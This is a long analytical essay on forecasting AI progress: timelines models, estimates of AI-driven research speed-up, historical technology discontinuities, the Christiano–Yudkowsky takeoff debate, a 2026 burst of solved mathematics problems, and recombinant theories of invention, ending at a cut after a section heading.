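In December 2025 the group replaced both methods with one model, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It forecasts an "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecast date was three to five years later than in the previous model, largely because the group assumed smaller gains in research speed before full automation. Better data soon moved the forecast earlier, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that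 Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. The model is still sensitive to the one that sets how much harder or easier each successive doubling of the time horizon is. Changing it could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters and does not use the time horizon.

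AI Futures Project's latest update, published on 16 August 2026, largely avoids the problem by adding two other ways of forecasting the Automated Coder. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median guesses are that uplift is 2 now, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that uplift will be 20 at the Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

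The table changes one of these guesses at a time. The alternative values come from the update, and the dates are calculated from August 2026 by simple arithmetic.

| Assumption | Months needed | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| Current uplift is 4, as Anthropic's staff estimated in April | 13 | September 2027 |
| Current uplift is 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | 44 | Spring 2030 |
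| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Required uplift is 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

These dates span less than three years, compared with 21 years for the single parameter above. The new approach is less fragile, though it still assumes that the doubling time won't lengthen. In the full model, the doubling time shortens as the Automated Coder approaches.

Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from uplift, revenue and the time horizon. That is mildly reassuring, but the same person guessed the parameters for all three, and the authors say they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. The update also simulates the training of new models for the first time, which makes progress after automation somewhat slower. All the group's dates now assume that developers go as fast as they technically can. Halstead's probabilities for an Automated Coder are 60% by January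 2030 and 80% by January 2035, lower than the model's 70% and almost 90%, to allow for factors the model leaves out.

### How much AI has sped up research so far

The lower bound of 1.04 comes from a METR study of programmers, which found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought these figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Companies report much higher figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer adds eight times as much code a day as before, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone must have made researchers more than twice as productive, but others at METR disagree.

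Staff surveys are hard to interpret because people may mean different things by "four times as productive". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict definition, under which AI helps as much as if every employee did everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking. It considers a fourfold gain in this sense very unlikely. METR (2026), in a May review of an Anthropic risk report, also judged such a survey weak evidence because of its small sample, the wording of its questions and earlier research showing that people judge their own speed-up badly.

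METR's November assessment of Anthropic avoids some of these problems by measuring the models themselves. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. On Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. The result also depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz reports that the estimate was about 1.7 before Anthropic's newest internal models were included.

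In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

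Cotra explains that doubling the pace of progress would require a much larger gain in researchers' speed. The earlier guess was that effective compute grows 50-fold a year, with 5-fold from training compute and 10-fold from software. At double the pace, it would grow 2,500-fold. If training compute still grows 5-fold, software must supply the other 500-fold, which is 2.7 times its old pace on a logarithmic scale. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula with equal weights, labour must then speed up by the square of 2.7, or about 7-fold. Cotra's own range is 4 to 9. If progress speeds up by METR's all-developer figure of 1.4 instead of doubling, the same steps give less than 3-fold. Moderate uncertainty about the pace of model progress therefore leads to very large uncertainty about how much faster researchers must work.

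Diminishing returns increase the labour needed to speed up software progress. A one-off rise in labour speeds it up only for a time, because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, so labour has to keep growing faster to hold the new pace. Cotra therefore guesses that the uplift at Anthropic may now be about 10-fold, close to the 12-fold that its staff report informally. Those reports have the usual weaknesses of surveys, and the agreement between the two figures depends on assuming that AI caused the whole acceleration.

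METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. It thinks other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80% estimate. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

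A rival explanation doesn't require AI to be speeding up research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that the blogger nostalgebraist began in 2024, a recent post compares the companies one by one. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning training arrived, but Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company has sped up once, by a similar factor, so Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later. Coding agents can't explain OpenAI's acceleration, because they weren't good enough in 2024.

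The explanations lead to different forecasts. If late reasoning training is the cause, Anthropic's models should keep improving at about twice the old rate. If research feedback is strong, the rate should rise again in 2027, and other developers with similar tools should speed up too. If AI has given researchers a large one-off boost and $r$ is low, the rate should drift back down. The public evidence favours some real speed-up from AI, since code output, staff reports and METR's private data all support this. But one year at a faster pace is too short to estimate $r$, so it is still unclear whether the speed-up will lead to further speed-ups.

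The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that the lab's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much weaker than AI improving itself alone. Kavukcuoglu gave no number, so his remark can't confirm or contradict METR's estimate for Anthropic. AI could even be a major factor without making capabilities rise any faster than before. As ideas get harder to find, a lab needs more research each year to keep capabilities rising at the same rate, and AI may be supplying some of that extra research.

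## Testing for sudden jumps

Research feedback would bend a capability curve gradually, and forecasters who measure often enough would see the bend. Some technologies have instead jumped far above their earlier trend in a single step. Such a jump is called a discontinuity, and its size is the number of years the earlier trend would have taken to reach the same level. To allow for discontinuities in AI, forecasters need a way to recognise them and a base rate, which is how often they have happened in comparable cases.

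### How AI Impacts measures a jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) looks for jumps in the history of technology. The researchers choose a metric, such as the height of the tallest structure, and collect its record values. At each new record, they estimate how fast the metric had been improving, usually by fitting a straight line or an exponential. They then calculate how many years the improvement would have taken at that rate and subtract the years it actually took.

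In their example, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. That gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it is worth 10 to 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it is worth more. It calls a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was regular enough for the new point to lie clearly outside any plausible continuation of it. Even a very large jump may not be robust if the earlier trend rests on a few scattered records, such as those from the Middle Ages.

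Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports on 37 trends (the project's summary page counts 38). Ten events caused large robust jumps, and about 32% of the trends had at least one such jump. Another five events caused moderate robust jumps. A further 48 events departed from the best-guess trend by at least ten years, but those trends were so unclear that Grace didn't find the departures remarkable.

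Neither of the two AI trends in the collection had a sudden jump. The ratings of the best chess programs rose from 1984 to 2018 without a jump of even ten years' progress. AlexNet, the neural network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, did not cause a jump in image recognition either, though the researchers had only two years of earlier competition results to compare it with.

Ten years of progress in a single jump is a very high threshold for AI. At METR's old doubling time of seven months, the time horizon would have to jump 145,000-fold to meet it. The one-off rise with the first reasoning models, about 5 ECI points, equalled roughly ten months of progress at the earlier pace. AI forecasters can use the same arithmetic, but they should measure jumps in months of progress rather than years.

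### What caused the largest jumps

Over about a thousand years, explosives improved from roughly half to twice the power of TNT by weight. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight. AI Impacts estimates that this jump equalled around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Nuclear weapons used a new source of energy, atomic nuclei, which store far more energy per unit of mass than chemical bonds do. Physicists also recognised the possibility late, when it was already worth an enormous effort, and the Manhattan Project then spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. A chain reaction also needs a critical mass of material, so the technology has a built-in threshold.

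The 7,000-year figure assumes that the earlier trend was exponential. A fourfold gain in a thousand years is one doubling every 500 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes about 11.1 doublings, so this rough calculation gives 5,600 years. A linear trend through the same history would give three million years. If the metric is explosive power per dollar, there may have been no jump, since AI Impacts found no clear improvement there, though the evidence is weak.

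The jump in transatlantic speed in 1919 had a different cause. John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in about 16 hours, at around four times the speed of the fastest liner. In AI Impacts' series for military payloads, the flight was 351 years ahead of the trend. But aeroplanes had been getting faster for 16 years. The Wright brothers' machine of 1903 flew at up to 30 miles an hour, about the average speed of the record liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships, but it could fly only a few hundred feet and the crossing takes about 1,600 miles. By the time aeroplanes had the range, they were far faster than ships, so the first crossing added all those years of gradual improvement to the record at once.

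Someone plotting the speed and range of aeroplanes could have predicted that jump. Grace makes the same point about the first intercontinental missile, in 1957. Rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes, and an unpowered missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean.

Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough, gave much less warning. The highest known temperature for superconductivity had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and physicists thought the standard theory ruled it out above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that reached roughly that limit. A year later a related one worked at over 90 kelvin, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year, 14 times the old pace. Forecasters had no trend in superconducting ceramics to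 plot before 1986.

### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts calls its 32% figure a loose upper bound on the share of technology trends that contain large jumps, because it looked for trends that people suspected of jumping. Suppose that only 50 of 1,000 trends contain a large jump, and that researchers following up promising suggestions study 12 of those 50 and 26 of the other 950. They would find jumps in 32% of their sample, although the true rate is 5%. The true share could still be higher than 32%, since the researchers studied some trends over fairly short periods and could have missed jumps outside them.

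The forecaster Nuño Sempere started instead from 50 technologies on a Wikipedia list, whose editors probably weren't thinking about jumps. Sempere judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably didn't. Of the 19, 12 were "big", or 24% of all 50 technologies. Sempere based these judgments mostly on each technology's Wikipedia entry, and admits that somebody interested in jumps may see too many.

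Sempere guesses that about a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' test for a large robust jump, which would be 4 out of 50, or 8%. The two projects had eight technologies in common, and AI Impacts had confirmed a jump in three of them. If the same share of the 12 passed, the rate would be 9%. Eight cases are very few, but I would still start from near 10% rather than 32%.

Some of the 12 also look doubtful on closer inspection. One is the transistor, by which Sempere meant the type now used in almost all chips. It was at first slower and less reliable than the competing type, and computing power per dollar kept improving at about the same rate when it appeared. Powered flight was a real jump from no capability to some, but few people had been working on it and the first aeroplanes had little practical effect.

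A forecast for the next decade also needs a yearly rate. Among technologies that had a big jump, the first came on average 88 years after the technology began (or after 1750, for older ones), so Sempere uses a rate of about 1% a year for such technologies. Multiplying this by the 10% chance of ever having a large robust jump gives 0.1% a year, or 1% in a decade. For AI, Sempere raised the chance of ever having such a jump to 30% and the yearly rate to 2%, an adjustment Sempere says wasn't principled. Together, these give a chance of between 5% and 6% in a decade.

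These small probabilities apply to jumps equal to about a century of progress. Neither project counted jumps equal to ten months or three years of progress, which are the ones most likely to make an AI forecast wrong, so neither provides a base rate for them.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky

People have long argued about whether AI itself will advance in a sudden jump. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* begins its history of the debate in 2008, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, debated the economist Robin Hanson, who expected gradual change like the Industrial Revolution. In 2021 Yudkowsky had a similar debate with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher.

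Christiano thinks that metrics rarely jump when many people are trying hard to improve them, because if a large gain is available, somebody has usually taken part of it already. New methods that improve faster tend to start out worse than the old ones. When they catch up, progress speeds up, but the metric does not jump. Many bad cars were built before cars replaced horses, for example. Christiano allows for exceptions, such as when nothing works at all until somebody has made an enormous upfront investment.

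Christiano guessed that about 10% of progress on problems people care about, measured on a logarithmic scale, comes from big jumps. AI Impacts found that large robust jumps accounted for 16% of logarithmic progress in an average trend. The two definitions of a big jump differ, but AI Impacts chose trends that were suspected of containing jumps, so its figure should be on the high side and fits Christiano's guess fairly well.

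Yudkowsky replies that whether a much better method exists doesn't depend on how hard people have worked on the current one. Once somebody finds it, AI could go quickly from modest to overwhelming effects. One commenter on Yudkowsky's side pointed out that breeders have made horses faster by perhaps a quarter since the mid-nineteenth century, and that a forecast of transport based on this smooth trend would have been completely wrong. Early cars existed, but they were bad, and investors in horses had little reason to watch them. Yudkowsky also objects to demands for early signs of a coming change, which he compares to asking what effect *Homo erectus* had on global warming.

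Much of this disagreement is about which curve to look at. If a small group invents something that overtakes a crowded field, a defender of Christiano can say the invention was its own, uncrowded field. To make the theory testable, someone has to name the metric and say how much effort is going into it before the jump.

Christiano did clearly forecast that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. On his view, AI that is somewhat too weak to transform the world in a year will already have had very large effects. Yudkowsky's view allows the one-year doubling, or something more drastic, to come first. Nobody can check the forecast yet, and fast progress in AI over the last two years is compatible with both views.

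They also gave odds on a nearer event, an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at about 8%, and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) recounts that several models solved five of the six problems in July 2025. Both had thought the event unlikely, but Yudkowsky had given it at least twice the probability, so a reader who had been evenly split between them should shift modestly, to about 67% for Yudkowsky.

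Base rates do little to settle the matter. One researcher who leans towards Christiano's view accepted 24% as a reasonable estimate of the chance that a field has a big jump at some point in its history, but put the chance of one happening just as AI reaches roughly human level at less than 5%. The first estimate also covers jumps at other times, such as 2012 or 2040.

### How a metric can create a jump

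In 1858 the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic carried a 98-word message in 16 hours, when ships took over a week. For a 140-character message, AI Impacts calculates a jump equal to 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate. But the cable was so slow that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship, so a plot of speeds for messages that long would have shown no progress.

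GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, raises the same problem. Its loss was about what the existing scaling trend predicted, although its size looks like a jump. It had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), ten times as many as the largest earlier language model, which Microsoft had announced a few months before.

Multi-step tasks can also make smooth progress look like a jump, because they magnify small changes in per-step reliability. If a model must get all 50 steps of a task right, and succeeds at each independently with probability $p$, its chance of finishing is $p^{50}$.

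| Chance of getting each step right | 1-step task | 10-step task | 50-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 90% | 61% |

The model's success rate rises by nine percentage points on single steps, but more than a hundredfold on the 50-step task. A small test makes the increase look even more abrupt. With 100 questions and a true success rate of 0.5%, the model has a 60% chance of getting none right, in which case the chart shows zero.

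A forecaster who can measure single steps has an advantage. Suppose the error rate per step halves every year, from 10% to 5% and then to 2.5%. Success on the whole task rises from 0.5% to 8% to 28%. Someone who saw only the first two scores might add the same gain again and predict 15%, or multiply by the same factor again and get 115%, which is impossible. Someone who tracked the error rate could assume it would halve again and correctly predict 28%.

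This arithmetic was central to a dispute about "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) used the term for abilities that larger models have but smaller models lack, and that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict. On some arithmetic problems, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then did much better.

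Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that over 92% of the reported cases in one large collection of tasks appeared under two ways of scoring. One gives credit only if the answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many symbols it got wrong, the improvement was smooth. They also made ordinary image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them more harshly.

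The choice of metric explains many of the jumps, but probably not all of them. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* noted that some irregularity remains even with a better metric. It is also much easier to find a metric that shows smooth progress after an ability has appeared than to pick the right one beforehand.

The jump still matters even if a different measure shows smooth progress. An employer who needs all 50 steps done correctly has no use for a system that succeeds once in 200 attempts, but may well use one that succeeds 61% of the time. The practical effect is therefore as sudden as the jump in the score. Schaeffer and colleagues show that this jump need not come from a sudden change inside the model, which gives forecasters a chance of predicting it.

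### The mathematics of 2026

The largest recent candidate for a jump is in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, when no year had more than four.

AI Impacts' procedure requires a past rate of progress. The 32 results equal more than 34 years of progress at the average rate since 1992, but only eight at the rate of the best year. After subtracting the half-year that passed, the 34-year figure is well inside AI Impacts' "moderate" range and the eight-year figure is below it.

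Two other sources give a baseline that doesn't depend on djbinder's list. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* estimates how long conjectures collected from Wikipedia stay open. The data fit an exponential with a half-life of 117 years, or about 0.6 resolutions a year for every 100 open conjectures. The second source is the mathematician Ben Green's list of 100 open problems. According to *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), 13 of the list's 101 entries have resolutions dated from 2019 to 2025, or just under two a year.

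| Baseline | Resolved per year | Years of progress in 32 results |
|---|---|---|
| Conjectures on Wikipedia | 0.6 per 100 open | 54 |
| djbinder's list, average for 1992–2025 | 0.9 at most | More than 34 |
| Green's list, 2019–2025 | 1.9 | 17 |
| djbinder's list, best year before 2026 | 4 | 8 |

I think the average is the right baseline for the size of the jump, because a single best year is mostly luck. If about 30 problems were solved at random times over 34 years, at a constant rate, there would be a 35% chance of at least one year with four or more. The best year is still useful as a robustness check. Even if mathematicians had kept solving four problems a year, only two results would have been expected in six months, so 32 is far more than the old trend could produce.

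The average also has weaknesses. Bergal warns that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, and that especially hard problems may become more famous. djbinder's ranking could have a similar bias if papers stop mentioning a problem once it is solved. Recorded solution dates are also unreliable. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a well-known website of problems posed by Paul Erdős changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier.

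The choice of curve can matter even more than the choice of rate. AI Impacts found that the *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of British warships. But the growth in warship size was closer to a hyperbola, and against that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead. The history of AI gives a reason to expect a steep rise in 2026, but the history of solved problems gives no comparable reason.

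### Did ability cross a threshold?

In July 2025 the best models could solve Olympiad problems, hard puzzles with known answers. In early 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt was asked in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* for the hardest problem AI could solve, and he still gave an Olympiad gold medal as a good baseline. By August, AI had helped to resolve three problems on the well-known lists that *Q* examined, one on Stephen Smale's list and two on Green's, though one of Green's was only half resolved. In October OpenAI published results on 372 open problems at once, and in November Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. The difficulty of the hardest problem AI could solve rose in stages, much as Christiano would expect, while the number of famous problems solved rose sharply.

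A steady rise in ability can produce that pattern. Suppose the difficulty of 100 problems follows a bell curve with an average of 190 points and a standard deviation of 10, and AI can solve every problem below its own level. AI starts at 164 and gains 7 points every six months, the recent pace of the ECI. The total solved goes from under 1 to 3, 12, 31, 58, 82 and 95. The number of new solutions per half-year climbs from about 2 to 27 and then falls to 13, although ability rises at a constant rate.

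The real count rose faster than this. Getting from 1 solved problem to 33 in six months requires ability to rise by 1.9 standard deviations of problem difficulty. If ability rose by only 7 points, the standard deviation must be about 3.7, and nearly all 100 problems would lie within a year's progress of one another. That range seems too narrow for problems from so many parts of mathematics. If the standard deviation is 10, ability must have risen by 19 points, which is 16 months of progress in six. Mathematics would then have been ten months ahead of the trend instead of 34 years. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has placed famous conjectures on the ECI scale and some of the 100 were solved before 2026. Still, they show that an ordinary burst of progress in ability could produce an extraordinary rise in the number of problems solved.

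The number of attempts also rose. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to its model, so the 372 are roughly 9% of those it tried. The model solved 63% of the 372 completely and special cases of another 27%. A typical result took about three hours of computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. No group of mathematicians has ever worked through 4,000 open problems in one project. Cheap attempts would have raised the number of results even without better models, and they help explain why so many arrived on one day.

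The data don't support the narrower explanation that AI had become good at finding counterexamples, which can settle a famous conjecture without much theory. Only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results (21%) are counterexamples. djbinder finds that counterexamples make up a fifth of AI results among the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

As of August 2026, other fields had not all changed in the same way as mathematics. *Q* found a sharp rise in reports of software vulnerabilities. The widely used security library OpenSSL had 6 in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August. The paper found no clear acceleration in seven data series on faster or better algorithms, including chess programs and the theoretical number of operations needed to multiply matrices. A sudden gain in general ability should have shown up more evenly across fields, so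 the pattern fits the idea that AI reaches a useful level in different fields at different times. It could also reflect differences in spending, or companies keeping better algorithms secret.

Even in security, the size of the jump depends on the metric. In the first half of 2026, one database recorded 45% more published vulnerabilities than in the six months before, but only 10% more that attackers were known to have exploited. Exploitation often comes months or years after publication, so the 10% figure may still rise.

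AI Impacts' procedure cannot give a finite size for one mathematical result. The Riemann hypothesis is that certain points where a particular function equals zero, all known to lie within a vertical strip, lie on the strip's centre line. Until October, mathematicians could rule out only a region along each edge that narrows towards zero width, so the width known to be empty along the strip's whole length was zero. OpenAI's model then proved that a quarter of the strip is empty, an eighth on each side, and the November proof ruled out the rest apart from the centre line. Because the earlier rate of progress was zero, the procedure would count the advance as an infinite number of years of progress.

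In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens describes the October result as something he had thought "was complete science fiction". His surprise points to a common complaint that, in hindsight, somebody can nearly always find a metric on which an event was smooth. Critics would rather ask whether the people affected had time to react. Mathematicians who followed AI closely had some warning from the spring and summer results, but those who judged by the history of their own field had almost none.

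The number of problems solved from a fixed list has to level off, as a benchmark score does. Adding new problems won't fully solve this, because good ones are scarce. Tao (2026) compares the situation to a lack of drinking water in a country surrounded by ocean, since anyone can invent endless open problems but very few of them teach mathematicians anything. A falling count in 2027 would therefore not show that AI had stopped improving.

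The next six months should help show which explanation is right. If ability keeps rising by 7 points per half-year and the famous problems are bunched together, the bell-curve model predicts about 60 more solutions from the list. If the problems are spread widely and the second half of 2026 was a burst, it predicts about 27.

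## Recombination in the history of invention

Forecasters who can't predict when the next jump in AI capability will come may still learn from how people invent things. According to an old theory, inventors make new technologies by combining existing ones. If so, the parts of the next AI breakthrough may already be in use, and a forecaster who knows them might hope to anticipate it.

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Commercial Innovation* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2019) traces the theory of invention as recombination to Abbott Payson Usher and Joseph Schumpeter, who wrote in the first half of the twentieth century. According to Teng, Schumpeter believed that economies develop through new combinations of existing things. Gutenberg's printing press, a standard example, combined movable type, paper, ink, advances in metalworking and a wine press (Jones, 2022, *Recipes and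 Economic Growth*).

In *The Nature of Technology* (2009), W. Brian Arthur emphasised that a finished technology becomes a component of later ones. GPS, for example, combines satellites, receivers and atomic clocks. The atomic clocks contain lasers and vacuum chambers. GPS is now a component of guided missiles and earthquake monitors.

### Weitzman's model

Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) turned the idea into a model of economic growth. In the model, researchers pair two existing ideas, spend money testing the pair, and sometimes get a new idea that can be paired with all the others. Weitzman's example is Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of materials as light bulb filaments before one worked.

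The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of components. With 100 components there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. With 1,000 components there are about 100 times as many pairs and 1,000 times as many triples.

The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* illustrates what follows. It starts with 100 ideas and assumes that researchers test every new pair in each round and that 1% of the pairs work. Continuing its arithmetic, and rounding down, gives this table:

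| Round | Ideas available | New pairs to test | New ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 | 15,720 |
| 7 | 17,591 | 152,963,460 | 1,529,634 |

The stock of ideas grows by between 40% and 90% in each of the first four rounds, which looks roughly exponential, and then grows much faster. But if each test costs $1 million, the entire US economy of 2020 could pay for only 21 million tests a year, far fewer than the 153 million pairs to be tested in round 7. From then on, the number of tests determines how many new ideas appear.

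Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, express this in an equation. Let $H$ be the number of new combinations, $R$ the total spending on research, and $\pi$ the chance that a combination works, which depends on the spending per combination:

$$\text{new ideas} = H\,\pi(R/H)$$

When $H$ is very large, each combination gets very little money, and its chance of success is roughly proportional to that money, so $\pi(R/H) \approx cR/H$ for some constant $c$. The number of new ideas is then $H \cdot \pi(R/H) \approx cR$, which doubles if research spending doubles but doesn't depend on the number of untested combinations.

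If research spending stays fixed, ideas accumulate at a constant rate. In Weitzman's model they grow exponentially, because useful ideas raise economic output and a constant share of output pays for more research. But when Tsur and Zemel let the economy choose how much to spend on research, they find that an economy with too little capital may stop doing research altogether.

Weitzman's result suggests that AI would speed up invention mainly by testing more combinations, or by picking better ones to test. Agrawal and colleagues study the second possibility. Chemists could in principle make more than $10^{60}$ small molecules that might serve as drugs, and an AI system that ranks them lets a laboratory test the most promising ones. If ranking raised the success rate from 1% to 5%, the same number of tests would yield five times as many successes.

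### Evidence from patents, words and recipes

Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014), in *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, tested the theory on US patents from 1790 to 2010. The US Patent Office labels each patent with one or more of about 161,000 codes, which describe the technologies that make it new. Youn and colleagues tracked how often patents introduced new codes and how often they introduced new combinations of codes.

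In the study, 77% of patents had at least two codes. The share with only one fell from nearly half in the nineteenth century to about 12%. Until around 1870, the numbers of patents, codes and combinations all grew together. After that, new codes became much rarer, but new combinations kept pace with patents. Throughout the period, about 60% of new patents had a new combination of codes, and the rest reused an earlier one.

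Patent codes show that people can describe most inventions as combinations, but not that inventors found them by combining things. With 161,000 codes there are about 13 billion possible pairs, so even a modest improvement can have a new combination. Many combinations are also between closely related technologies. In about half of recent patents with several codes, all the codes come from the same broad class. Even for the patent on recombinant DNA, which helped start the biotechnology industry, 20 of the 24 codes came from one class.

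The trend is uncertain too. Jones cites another study of US patents, by Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas, in which the share with a new combination rose from 50% in the 1800s to more than 75% in recent decades, instead of staying at 60%.

Fink and Teimouri (2019), in *The mathematical structure of innovation*, tested Arthur's point that finished technologies become parts. They used three collections: 38,970 English words made from 26 letters, 56,498 recipes made from 381 ingredients, and 1,363 drug therapies made from 901 drugs. They treated a combination, such as two ingredients that appear together, as a single new component, and calculated whether someone with a random selection of components could, on average, make more words, recipes or therapies than before.

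Most combinations didn't help, because each new component also makes the collection larger and harder to search. Only 3% of the letter combinations tested and 0.02% of the ingredient combinations increased the number of things one could make, though 44% of the drug combinations did. Of the combinations that helped, 97% to 99% were complete words, recipes or therapies rather than fragments. Repeating the best step 20 times, using only pairs, increased the number of things one could make 2- to 28-fold.

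The figure of 97% to 99% partly results from the method, so it supports Arthur less strongly than it appears to. Once a complete therapy counts as one component, anybody who draws that component can make the therapy immediately, whereas a fragment helps only someone who also has the other parts. The 28-fold gain is better evidence that reusing finished technologies can speed up invention, at least where the recipes are already known.

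### Do unusual combinations matter more?

Researchers can use citations to study which combinations are important. Uzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, analysed 17.9 million papers. For every pair of journals in a paper's reference list, they compared how often papers cited the two together with how often this would happen by chance. They called a paper conventional if its typical pair was more common than the typical pair in most papers, and novel if its most unusual pairs were rarer than expected by chance. They counted a paper as a "hit" if it was in the top 5% by citations over eight years.

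| Type of paper | Share that were hits |
|---|---|
| Conventional, with some novel pairs | 9.1% |
| Conventional, without novel pairs | 5.8% |
| Less conventional, with novel pairs | 5.3% |
| Less conventional, without novel pairs | 2.1% |

Papers that added a small amount of novelty to otherwise familiar work were the most likely to be highly cited. But they made up only about 7% of all papers and about 12% of the highly cited ones, so a forecaster who watched only these would have missed most of the highly cited papers.

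Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, modelled which combinations to expect, then checked what happened to the unexpected ones. They used 19.9 million biomedical papers, 541,448 physics papers and 6.5 million US patents. Their model gives a combination of keywords a high score if the keywords are closely related in earlier work and researchers have used them often. When trained on earlier years, it scored a combination from the next year above a random one at least 95% of the time.

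Such a model can tell plausible combinations from implausible ones, but it can't produce a short list of next year's discoveries, which limits its use for forecasting. Suppose one in 10,000 possible combinations appears in print next year, and the model flags 95% of those and 5% of the rest. It would flag about 500 combinations that don't appear for every one that does.

The combinations with the lowest probability under the model were the most successful. Nearly half of the biomedical papers with the most surprising keywords and mix of cited journals were in the top 10% by citations. The most surprising patents were twice as likely as others to be hits. Many of the successful papers came from scientists who solved a problem from a distant field and published the solution in that field.

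These studies include only work that people published or patented. If a scientist tries 50 strange combinations and publishes the one that works, strange combinations will look much more promising than they are. A forecaster therefore can't learn from the results how likely an untested combination is to succeed.

### Replacement and discovery

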